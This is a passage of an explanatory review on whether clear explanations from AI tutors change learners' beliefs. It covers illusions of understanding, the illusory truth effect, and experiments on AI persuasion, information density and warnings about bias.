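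People can also feel that they understand something without having had a lesson. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people think they know how things like zippers and bicycles work until they try to explain them in detail. Their confidence then drops sharply, as *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

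The fluency illusion is usually about how much a person will remember, while the illusion of explanatory depth is about how well she could explain a mechanism. The minimum wage student could have both. She may overestimate her next quiz score and also believe she could explain why employers want fewer workers at $12 an hour, when she has only seen that 900 is less than 1,000. She would find out whether she can explain it by trying to do so to a friend.

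Worked examples may strengthen the second illusion. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025), in *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, point out that explainer videos usually illustrate an abstract principle with examples, and that learners can mistake a superficial grasp of the examples for a grasp of the principle. The tutor's imaginary town with 1,000 workers is one such example. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a similar effect in a study where people read explanations of an AI system's decisions. They felt they understood the system but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases.

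### A wrong explanation can feel just as clear

Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022), in *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, studied what happens when an explanation is wrong. They had noticed that some online physics videos present misconceptions as science and still get good ratings. One possible reason is that a misconception close to everyday experience is more attractive than the correct account. For instance, a moving object keeps moving unless a force such as friction stops it, but pushing a shopping trolley makes it seem obvious that the object needs a constant push.

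An experiment with 149 physics learners who knew little about the topic compared two videos of similar length that were equally easy to understand. One was scientifically correct and the other relied on misconceptions. The video with misconceptions left learners feeling strongly that they understood the topic, although their knowledge did not justify it.

Calibration error could miss this problem. If a test covered only what the video taught, a viewer might predict a score of 80% and get 80%, an error of zero. Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer note that a learner who feels she has understood an incorrect explanation is right in a narrow sense. They therefore use a broader definition, in which a learner has an illusion of understanding if she believes that the explanation is correct and clear, that she has understood it, and that she needs no further instruction, but is wrong about at least part of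 this.

This definition suits a slanted lesson better than calibration error does. A student who gets the lesson against rent control may understand it perfectly and predict her quiz score exactly. Her mistake would be to think that she now understands rent control, when she has learned why landlords leave the market but not why tenants want a cap. If she also concludes that she needs no further instruction, she won't look for the tenants' reasons. The comparison with physics is limited, because a physicist can say exactly where the video went wrong, while the slanted lesson contains no false statement.

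Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer found that learners with less prior knowledge were more prone to the illusion. They also cite an earlier experiment in which learners believed they understood the physics about equally well whether a text or a video explained it, so the effect probably doesn't depend on video.

### When the explanation comes from a chatbot

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared how well people learning from AI felt they understood the material with how well they actually understood it. The 85 participants, mostly university students, each used one of four chatbots, first to learn an academic concept in six to eight minutes and then to solve a puzzle about weighing coins on a balance. After each task, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

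One chatbot was a standard one that gave a complete answer. The other three belonged to a system called Deep3, which the researchers built to make students think harder:

- The explain-back mode gave an answer and then asked the student to put it in her own words.
- The contrast mode raised counterarguments and common misconceptions, which the student could respond to or ignore.
- The guided-hint mode withheld the solution and nudged her towards the next step.

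Users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but they scored the lowest of the four groups on both tasks, with 1.90 out of 3 on the concept and 1.40 out of 4 on the puzzle. One participant said of this chatbot that you "don't use that much brain cells". Users of the explain-back mode rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher on the concept, at 2.36. One of them recalled, "I had to check just to be sure if I understood it right", which is the kind of checking that a fluency illusion is thought to discourage.

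With both scales converted to 0–100%, the standard chatbot's users rated themselves at 91% and scored 63%, a gap of 28 points. Explain-back users rated themselves at 83% and scored 79%, a gap of 4 points. These gaps are only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether a self-rating of "4 out of 5" should correspond to any particular test score.

The differences in marks for the concept were also small enough to be due to chance. The puzzle result was firmer, with users of guided hints scoring well above users of the standard chatbot (d = 1.14). It is harder to tell why, because Deep3's answers were also shorter than the standard chatbot's, and only Deep3 offered summaries and quizzes. Since every participant used a chatbot, the experiment can't show whether the standard one made people more overconfident than a textbook would have.

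Contractor and Reyes did include students without AI, and they measured gains from access to AI of 7.2 percentage points immediately afterwards and 3.9 a week later. These gains are the best evidence against the simple view that chatbots produce confidence instead of knowledge. About three in ten students with access to AI never used it. For those who did, the estimated gain on the first test was 10.4 points.

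Both results warrant caution. More students with AI access than without it broke the rules of the first test, which could account for about a fifth of the gain by the researchers' rough calculation. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, but its 3.9-point gain is less statistically certain (p = 0.068, so a gap at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time if AI made no difference). The students with access also wrote somewhat better essays (by 0.24 standard deviations) without AI a week later. The average effect in 14 other experiments on AI and learning was 0.19, so the results are not unusual.

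How students used the chatbot may have affected their scores. Of those who used it, 61% only worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% only had it do the work for them. A week later, those who only worked with it scored 0.24 standard deviations above the students without AI, and those who only had it do the work scored 0.24 below. Very few students were in the latter group, and students chose how to use the chatbot, so keener students may simply have asked for more explanations.

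Students with AI access learned more than those without it, but they didn't feel that they had. After studying, students without access rated their knowledge at 4.79 on a scale from 0 to 10, up from 1.56 before, and those with access gave almost the same rating. Students with access also enjoyed the work more, which is in tension with the argument in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) that the features students like in AI tutors may undermine learning.

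After the test a week later, Contractor and Reyes asked students how many questions they had got right, and how many they would have got right in the other group. Both groups thought they had scored about 37%, but the true average was 51%. Students who had had AI access thought it had added 3.0 points to their score, close to the measured 3.9, while those who had studied without AI thought it would have added 25.5. The close match is partly luck, since the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 8 points. Students with access were less accurate about other people, whom they expected to gain 11.2 points.

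The two experiments' results may differ because of what students did before rating themselves. In the trial, they had just tried to write a 500-word essay, which exposes gaps in understanding much as explaining how a bicycle works does. Deep3's standard chatbot didn't require anything similar. If so, students who read an explanation and move on are more likely to overestimate what they have learned than students who have to use it.

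Other evidence on AI and confidence is mixed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam without it and didn't notice the decline. In a small statistics course described in *Beyond Access* (2026), students with unrestricted AI tended to be underconfident and those without it overconfident. These results show that learners can overestimate or underestimate what they know, but not that AI generally makes them overconfident. A student's feeling that she understood the tutor is therefore poor evidence of how much she learned.

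### Confidence about the lesson and beliefs beyond it

These researchers measured what learners knew, or thought they knew, about cocoa, signal detection or the physics in a video. None of them tested whether a clear explanation changes anyone's view on a contested question.

A student can be sure she understands the supply and demand model and still doubt that it describes her town. People tend to rate statements as truer when they are easier to process, and research on this "truth effect" is more directly relevant to whether she accepts the model.

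## How ease of understanding turns into belief

The third step from a slanted lesson to a changed opinion is accepting a claim as true. A student may take this step because the claim is easy to follow, without any new reason to believe it. Psychologists have studied a similar effect since 1977, but mostly with trivia.

### Ease as a clue to truth

Someone who hears that rent caps reduce the supply of flats usually can't check it on the spot, so she has to go by clues. On the standard account, ease becomes one of them in three steps:

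1. The claim is easy to take in, perhaps because she has met it before or because the sentence is short and plain.
2. The ease makes the claim feel familiar and in line with what she already knows.
3. She treats this feeling as a sign that the claim is true.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which the ease is unrelated to the content. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz found that people rated statements as truer when the print was easy to read. People also seem to learn how to interpret ease. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) note in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* that repetition, which usually makes statements seem truer, can have the opposite effect once people have come to associate ease with falsehood.

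Treating ease of understanding as a sign of truth is often reasonable. A true statement tends to fit with other things people know, and they have probably heard it more often than any particular false version. An anonymous reviewer in the *Peer Review File* (2026) for the meta-analysis similarly argues that ease accompanies coherence, agreement among people and other good signs of truth, and that people make mistakes because they don't notice where the ease came from. A tutor can make a claim easy to follow with round numbers and a familiar example, but neither makes the claim more likely to be true.

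### The truth effect and its size

In the standard experiment, participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, such as claims about the height of a mountain. They may also rate how interesting each statement is. Minutes or weeks later, they rate how true each statement is in a second list, which mixes repeated statements with new ones. The truth effect is the average rating of the repeated statements minus the average rating of the new ones. Participants get no evidence for the repeated statements in between, so a higher rating comes from having seen them before.

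Ye and colleagues combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect as g, which is d adjusted slightly for small samples. In their *Supplementary Information* (2026), the average was 0.57, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.51 to 0.64. Correcting for small-study effects lowered the average to 0.37, with an interval from 0.30 to 0.44.

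Small-study effects arise when small studies report larger effects than big ones. A common reason is that small studies with unimpressive results stay unpublished. The correction fits a line through the studies:

expected effect = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error)²

The standard error measures how much a study's result would vary by chance, and it is larger in small studies. So β₀ is the effect to expect from a study so big that chance plays no part. Suppose that studies with a standard error of 0.1 average 0.40 and studies with a standard error of 0.3 average 0.64. Then β₁ is (0.64 − 0.40) / (0.09 − 0.01) = 3, and β₀ is 0.40 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.37. (These numbers are invented, but they show how a literature full of effects above 0.37 can point to a true effect of that size.)

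On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, the corrected effect would raise the average rating from, say, 4.00 to 4.37. The estimate is inexact because the method works less well when studies differ as much as these do, and because Ye and colleagues had to fill in statistics that many studies left out. Other ways of filling them in gave corrected estimates from 0.35 to 0.44. It would still be hard to argue that the effect is zero.

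The size of the truth effect depends heavily on what participants do when they first see a statement. If they judge its truth straight away, the later effect is only 0.10, which is compatible with no effect. It is 0.47 if they just read or listen, and 0.42 if they do an unrelated task. A student preparing for an exam mostly asks what the tutor means and what she needs to remember. If she rarely asks whether what the tutor says is true, her reading is more like the conditions with the larger effects.

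Ease may not be the whole explanation for the truth effect. According to another account, referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people judge a well-connected statement to be true. The two accounts are compatible, and Ye and colleagues caution that their results don't distinguish between them.

### Facts and opinions

Trivia is a poor substitute for a contested question, because hardly anyone has a stake in the height of a mountain. Ye and colleagues at first left opinions out of their analysis and added them after reviewers asked for the comparison. The corrected estimates are:

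| Kind of statement | Number of effect sizes | Truth effect (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 83 | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
| False | 81 | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.42 |
| Neither true nor false (e.g. opinions, meaningless sentences) | 12 | 0.31 | 0.12 to 0.49 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 12 | 0.47 | 0.20 to 0.73 |
| News headlines | 43 | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |

The categories overlap because Ye and colleagues sorted the studies twice, by whether the statements were true and by their format. Repetition appears to increase belief in opinions too, but a dozen effect sizes are too few to tell whether the effect is larger or smaller than for facts.

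Three experiments in the meta-analysis, with 552 participants in total, compared facts and opinions directly. Some opinions were general, such as "The refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s". Others were political, such as "The death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime". Participants saw a set of statements once, played Tetris for five minutes, and then rated the truth of those statements and new ones from 1 to 7.

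In one of the experiments, 186 people first sorted the statements into topics such as sport or history. Repetition then raised the ratings of true facts, general opinions and political opinions by 0.12 points each, or about 0.13 standard deviations. The average rating for political opinions rose from 4.71 to 4.83. This effect is real but very small, about a third of the average effect in the meta-analysis.

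In the other two experiments, participants first decided whether each statement was a fact or an opinion. Repetition still made facts seem truer, but it no longer did so for opinions. General opinions that participants had correctly labelled as opinions seemed slightly less true when repeated. The sorting task may also have made new opinions seem less true. People who had sorted facts from opinions gave new political opinions an average truth rating of 4.14, compared with 4.71 from those who had sorted by topic. These were different groups in separate experiments, so the gap could have another cause.

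Lessons seldom ask students to identify opinions. When a tutor explains that price ceilings shrink supply and adds that they do more harm than good, it states both claims in the same tone, and the student may well group them by topic, as "economics", without separating fact from opinion. If so, the truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer, could extend to the tutor's opinions, but the best available comparison suggests that a single repetition would add little to the student's belief in them.

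### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were general trivia and exam questions from school to professional level. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) are now well out of date, but the experiment is mainly about how people judge the answers they read.

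In the experiment on length, 179 people each rated 40 answers. Some answers had a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some had a short one (24 to 34 words), and some had none, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The answers also varied in how sure the model sounded. The model had chosen its answer to each question before it wrote any of the explanations, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate.

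People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none. The data were 25 times as likely if the length of the explanation affected confidence as if it didn't, and the evidence that short explanations raised confidence was even stronger.

Longer explanations would justify extra confidence if they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose someone gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. A useful explanation might move her to 80% when the answer is right and 40% when it is wrong. An explanation that moves her to 70% in both cases only makes her more trusting. Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted longer explanations more but didn't judge the answers any better. They measured judgement with AUC, the chance that a person is more confident in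 a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

Participants knew little about the exam questions, which makes them similar to learners. In the experiments with these questions, they also gave their own answers, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, participants were right 51% of the time and the model was right 52% of the time.

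This result probably arose because readers took length as a sign of knowledge or care, which is a different mechanism from ease of understanding. A 115-word explanation takes more effort to read than a nine-word sentence, so if ease alone drove confidence, the bare answer should have inspired the most confidence. AI tutors could have the same effect, since their explanations are often long.

### Detail and tone

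In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how far AI responses changed people's existing beliefs about both facts and opinions, whereas Steyvers and colleagues studied whether people trusted an answer. The 304 participants, all in the US, each gave a view on 24 statements, read an AI response to each one and gave their view again. Half of the statements were factual claims, to which the AI always gave the correct answer. The others were opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and the AI supported the participant's first view half the time and opposed it the other half.

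The responses came in six versions, which combined two levels of detail with three levels of confidence. A response with little detail had one source and one key fact, while a detailed one had at least two sources, two key facts and two statistics. Low-confidence responses hedged with words like "might", high-confidence ones used words like "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones did neither. The medium-confidence responses needed no special instruction because the model rarely hedged by default.

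Participants answered on a scale from 0 to 100 on which they could not choose 50. Wu and colleagues subtracted 50, so that a positive number means agreement and a negative one means disagreement. If x₁ is the view before the AI response, x₂ is the view after it, and a is +1 when the AI supports the statement and −1 when it opposes it, then

belief shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

and a belief switch occurs when x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs. The student who moved from 62 to 47 on raising the minimum wage went from +12 to −3. If an AI had argued against the rise, her belief shift would be −1 × (−3 − 12) = 15, and she would also have switched. Someone who went from 90 to 75 would have the same shift of 15 without a switch, and a researcher who counted only switches would miss the change.

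Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed beliefs most. The average shift towards the AI's side was 15.6 points for neutral responses, 13.2 for very confident ones and 10.6 for hedged ones. Detail added an estimated 3.7 points to the shift and multiplied the odds of a switch (switches divided by non-switches) by about 2.4. A neutral tone multiplied those odds by about 2.1 compared with a hedged one, but very confident responses did not produce significantly more switches than hedged ones. Words like "undoubtedly" may put people on their guard when a response contradicts them, but Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

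People shifted their views more on factual claims than on opinions, by an average of 15.4 points compared with 10.9. The share of views on the AI's side rose from 63.3% to 80.0% for factual claims. For opinions, it rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after one short response to each. People who held their initial view strongly shifted less.

The result for opinions is fairly convincing evidence of a causal effect. If people drifted towards the middle when they answered again, the effect would mostly cancel out, because the AI took each side equally often. The drift would count as a move towards the AI when it disagreed with them and away from it when it agreed. People may also have changed their answers to be cooperative, which is harder to rule out because the instructions asked them to reconsider in light of the AI's response and the screen showed their earlier answer.

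Participants also had to say which side the AI had taken, and they were wrong 9.8% of the time. These mistakes help to explain why participants moved away from the AI's position after 19.3% of all responses. They did so in 75% of cases when they had misread the AI's side, compared with 13% when they had read it correctly. The AI's responses took a definite side, whereas a slanted lesson on rent control might never state one. Some students may therefore draw the opposite conclusion from the one the slant favours, and in an average their shifts would partly cancel out those of other students.

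### Does fluency persuade?

Repeating a statement makes people rate it as somewhat truer, plausibly because repetition makes it easier to process. Concluding from this that a clear explanation makes a learner accept a contested claim is an extrapolation, and concluding that her view of a policy then changes is a larger one.

One problem is that repetition and clarity are different. Ye and colleagues excluded studies that made statements easier to process in other ways, such as a clearer font, so their estimate of 0.37 applies only to repetition. One of their reviewers notes that changes in colour contrast have smaller effects than repetition does. A tutor's clarity comes mostly from good examples and well-ordered steps, and we can't infer their effect on belief from studies of repetition or print.

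A tutor does repeat its claims, though. The lesson against rent control could open with the claim that caps shrink supply, illustrate it with 800 lost flats and return to it in a quiz. The wording need not be identical, because Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between exact repetition and repetition of the gist. Repetition is probably the most direct way truth effect research applies to tutoring, and it would make the claim more believable even if the lesson were dull and hard to follow.

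Ease may also affect belief less when everything is easy to understand. In nearly all truth effect experiments, each person rates a mix of repeated and new statements, so the repeated ones stand out as easier. An AI tutor's explanations are all about equally easy to follow. Only five effect sizes come from experiments in which some people rated only repeated statements and others only new ones. Their average was 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is too wide to tell whether repetition still increases belief without that contrast.

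The detailed responses in Wu and colleagues' experiment contained more facts, statistics and sources, and a person who changes her mind because of a relevant statistic may be reasoning well. Nobody in the experiment rated how easy the responses were to follow, so its results can't separate the effect of ease from the effect of information. Information may be the more important cause of persuasion by AI.

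To isolate the effect of clarity, researchers would need two lessons with the same facts, arguments and length, one well organised and one clumsy, much as the lecture experiments changed the delivery but kept the content the same. They would also need to ask students about the policy as well as the lesson. Wu and colleagues came closest to this second step, but they asked about the same statement the AI had just discussed, so they did not measure off-target beliefs.

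A rating of truth also differs from an attitude. Ye and colleagues left out studies that asked people how much they agreed with a statement, and even a political opinion can seem truer to people without persuading them.

Fishbein's sum illustrates how a truth effect could change a student's belief without reversing her attitude. The student who valued higher pay at +3 and job losses at −4 thought higher pay 90% likely and large job losses 30% likely, which gave her an initial attitude of +1.5. If students' estimates of the likelihood of large job losses have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a truth effect of 0.37 standard deviations would raise her estimate by about 7 points, to 37%. Her attitude would fall to 0.9 × 3 − 0.37 × 4 = +1.22, so she would still favour the rise. She would have to think large job losses about 68% likely before her attitude turned negative.

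## New information and lowered guard as rival explanations

If ease of understanding adds only a little to belief, new information or a lowered guard may do more to change a learner's mind. The student who asked about the minimum wage may never have considered that employers want fewer workers at $12 an hour, and a new fact can be a reason to think again even if the tutor explains it badly. Or she may have lowered her guard. She thought she was doing her homework, so she didn't look for flaws in the lesson the way she would have if a restaurant owner had told her the same things.

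A lesson could work in all of these ways at once. To tell them apart, a researcher could change one thing about the lesson and see whether students' opinions still shift as much:

| Change to the lesson | If ease causes the shift | If information does | If a lowered guard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, clumsier explanation | Smaller shift | Same shift | Same shift |
| Equally clear, but half as many facts against the minimum wage | Same shift | Smaller shift | Same shift |
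| Same text, but students first hear that the tutor leans one way | Same shift | Same shift | Smaller shift |

In all the large experiments that bear on information and guard, the researchers told the AI to persuade.

### Facts per conversation

The largest of these experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants spent an average of nine minutes discussing an issue with a model that argued for a set position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is how much higher their average rating was afterwards than that of people who had no such conversation.

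The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions. When they told it only to be as persuasive as it could, it moved opinions by 8.34 points. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points, or 27% more. Telling it to frame the argument in terms of the person's own moral values worked less well than the basic instruction.

The researchers also measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in each conversation. When they compared the instructions, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all the versions of the chatbot, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. This figure describes differences between versions, not the share of persuasion that came from facts. Because the researchers randomly assigned instructions rather than numbers of facts,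 something else about fact-heavy answers, such as an air of expertise, may have helped.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. Then 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

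The AI's usual reply was 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. People's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned from it each fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them fell by only about half as much.

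Later facts probably add less than early ones. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have cost the AI 7.5 points, but it lost 4.2. (The 0.30 comes from the 2025 experiments, which used other models, so this is a rough comparison.)

Slowing the AI down reduced the number of facts, but it also gave people time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, fast messages may leave less room for that. If so, part of the AI's lead came from a lowered guard. They note that opinions people adopt without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, and that the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders'. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Both findings favour new information as the explanation, but neither is decisive.

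It is also unclear why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as Steyvers and colleagues' participants trusted longer explanations more without judging them any more accurately. Surprisingly, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. "Information" in these experiments therefore includes whatever people took for information, whether or not it was accurate.

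Research on conspiracy theories also suggests that facts matter. *Just the facts* describes an experiment in which 1,297 people discussed a conspiracy belief with GPT-4 in one of eight versions of the conversation. Most versions reduced belief. The ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, attributes the effect mainly to the factual content of the replies.

### The feeling of having learned something

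In the first experiment in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Johannes Walter, 2025), 811 Americans with a view on US support for Ukraine spent up to six minutes talking with GPT-4o. The chatbot argued for a middle position with half of them and discussed the topic with the rest without trying to change their minds. The persuading chatbot moved people 0.39 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale than the neutral one did. Participants trusted the persuading chatbot less and enjoyed talking to it less, but said that more of what it told them was new. A lowered guard can't easily explain why the chatbot that people trusted less shifted their views more.

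The second experiment was about immigration. Some participants talked to GPT-4o, some talked to a person who could earn a $1 bonus for persuading them, and some read a list of arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders also had. All three groups moved towards the middle, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. One would expect this if the arguments mattered more than the conversation.

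People who said they had learned more also moved further, especially if they trusted the source. But the link was weak. Each ten extra points on the 100-point learning scale went with 0.024 steps more movement, so the difference between reporting no learning and reporting the maximum would be only about a quarter of a step. In another of Walter's analyses, people who reported more learning ended up slightly further from the middle. In conversations with the chatbot, each additional argument went with less movement. Walter suggests that the extra arguments contained little that was new. Another possibility is that the chatbot kept arguing with people who had already made up their minds.

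Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found a much stronger link when they compared versions of a chatbot instead of individual people. Across 15 versions in one experiment and eight in another, support for a petition rose more with the versions that people said taught them more (r = 0.87 and 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

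None of these results separates the effect of information from the effect of fluency. In some of the lecture experiments, smooth delivery also made students feel they had learned more when they hadn't. If a chatbot's clarity both persuades people and makes them feel they have learned something, felt learning and persuasion will be correlated even if no new fact changed anyone's mind. Researchers would need to test what people actually learned to tell the two explanations apart.

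AI may be able to change people's beliefs without giving them new facts. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people decide whether to change US defence spending after talking to a neutral chatbot or to one of two that framed the question in terms of particular values. They controlled the content, and the value-framed chatbots still changed people's budgets. A tutor that describes rent control as "stabilisation" could have a similar effect without adding any facts.

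### Changing minds without changing behaviour

The petition experiments also tested whether a change in attitude leads to action. The 14,779 UK participants each talked to a chatbot about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and could then sign the petition with their name and email address. In the second experiment, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

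The versions that most increased support for the petitions were not the ones that got the most signatures. Felt learning, which was closely related to attitudes, was unrelated to signing. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight at getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, but had no advantage over other approaches, such as helping people plan when and how to act.

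Hackenburg and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Facts can persuade someone who disagrees, but a supporter who hasn't signed needs prompting more than further reasons to agree.

Whether a lesson changes behavior may also depend on the kind of fact it teaches. In the last of the 2026 experiments on AI and expert persuaders, people who heard from an AI what a donation to Save the Children would achieve gave 21.3 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had discussed something neutral. Professional fundraisers raised giving by only 6.6 pence. An economics lesson rarely explains what the student's own vote or signature would accomplish, so even if it moves her from 62 to 47 on raising the minimum wage, she may not act differently. Walter also found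 no significant change in his participants' behavior, such as how much money they gave to someone who disagreed with them.

### Persuasion knowledge and arguing back

Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced the idea of persuasion knowledge in 1994 in research on consumers. They argued that people learn throughout their lives how others try to influence them. Someone who recognises a tactic may look for what the speaker has left out, or argue back.

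This defence could fail in a lesson because the student doesn't notice anything pushing her towards a view. Stanford (2025) describes research by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, who found that people were more open to opposing policy positions when they thought an AI had written them. The participants saw AI as unbiased, well informed and having no intention to persuade. However, people can be willing to consider an argument without accepting it.

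A student might also notice that an AI tutor is pushing a view but not bother to resist it. Geoff Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view, but some people believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino's explanation is that people see no point in arguing with a machine whose opinions they can't change.

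Other researchers have not found this advantage for AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot reduced conspiracy beliefs with no meaningful difference between people who thought it was an AI and people who thought it was a human. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that AI-written policy messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between readers who saw an AI label and those who saw a human one.

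In one experiment, a chatbot was clearly less persuasive when people knew it was an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a Covid-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100 among those who knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much among those who thought they were talking to a person. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they argued back, and people saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers excluded 87 participants who doubted that they were talking to a person, which could make the human label look more effective, although those participants had started with similar beliefs.

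The topic may explain some of the disagreement. Few people mind losing an argument about when to exercise, but they may examine the source more closely when the subject is their health. A homework question about price ceilings is probably closer to the exercise example for most students, though it may not be for a student whose family struggles with rent.

Raising people's guard is a direct way to test whether it matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) did this with 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, including about the benefits of rent control. GPT-4.1 argued for the economists' position in three rounds of conversation. Among participants who received no warning, agreement with their original view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Among those who first read a strong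 warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, it fell by 0.86. The warning removed about 28% of the shift (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%), so most of the effect remained. The warned participants also wrote more and argued more, as expected if the warning had put them on their guard.

### Swedish students and a confident robot

The study closest to a classroom is González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi's *Sense and Sensibility* (2025). Forty Swedish high-school students each worked through eight true-or-false questions about electric circuits with a robot that had an animated face. The student answered first, the robot gave its answer with four arguments, and the student then answered again. By design, the robot gave the wrong answer to two easy questions.

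Students initially disagreed with the robot 139 times and gave way in 117 of those cases. On the two questions where the robot was wrong, they gave way in 34 of 45 disagreements. Stronger students were no better at resisting, and heavier users of language models gave way more often.

On four of the questions where the robot was right, it varied how sure it seemed through its wording, speech and facial expressions. Students gave way in 17 of 18 disagreements (94.4%) when it seemed certain, 19 of 23 (82.6%) when it was neutral and 10 of 14 (71.4%) when it seemed unsure. The basic arguments were the same, so this difference can't come from extra information, though it rests on only 55 disagreements. Wu and colleagues similarly found that hedged responses from an AI changed beliefs less than neutral ones.

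This is only weak evidence for a lowered guard. The robot openly argued for its answer, so students could see that it was trying to convince them. It was also right on six of the eight questions, and a student who is unsure about a circuit has good reason to defer to a source that seems knowledgeable. That reason applies less clearly to opinions, because there may be no correct answer. The experiment also didn't compare the robot with a human teacher, and students may defer to teachers just as often.

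### What a tutor shares with a persuader

New information has stronger support as an explanation than lowered guard. In the contest with the debaters, people were not told whether they were talking to an AI, so beliefs about AI can't easily explain the AI's lead. The evidence for lowered guard is more mixed. Suspicion clearly reduces persuasion, but people are probably not less suspicious of AI in general than of other people. If students do lower their guard with an AI tutor, it may be because they are in a lesson, a setting that none of these experiments tested.

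The results also don't show how much of a shift each cause explains. The warning about bias reduced the shift by 28%, and limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced it by about 30% (4.2 of roughly 14 points). But people who read the warning may still have trusted the chatbot somewhat, and the slower AI still made 12 claims per conversation.

Like these persuaders, an AI tutor gives many facts and answers every follow-up question. The follow-up answers may matter less than the facts. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word text, but Walter found no such advantage when readers got the same list of arguments as the chatbot. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments.

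An AI tutor also has the role of an expert. In Tech Policy Press, researchers describe an experiment in which people changed their beliefs more if they thought the AI was a human expert, but not if they thought it was ChatGPT. So being seen as an expert may add less to an AI tutor's persuasiveness than to a human teacher's.

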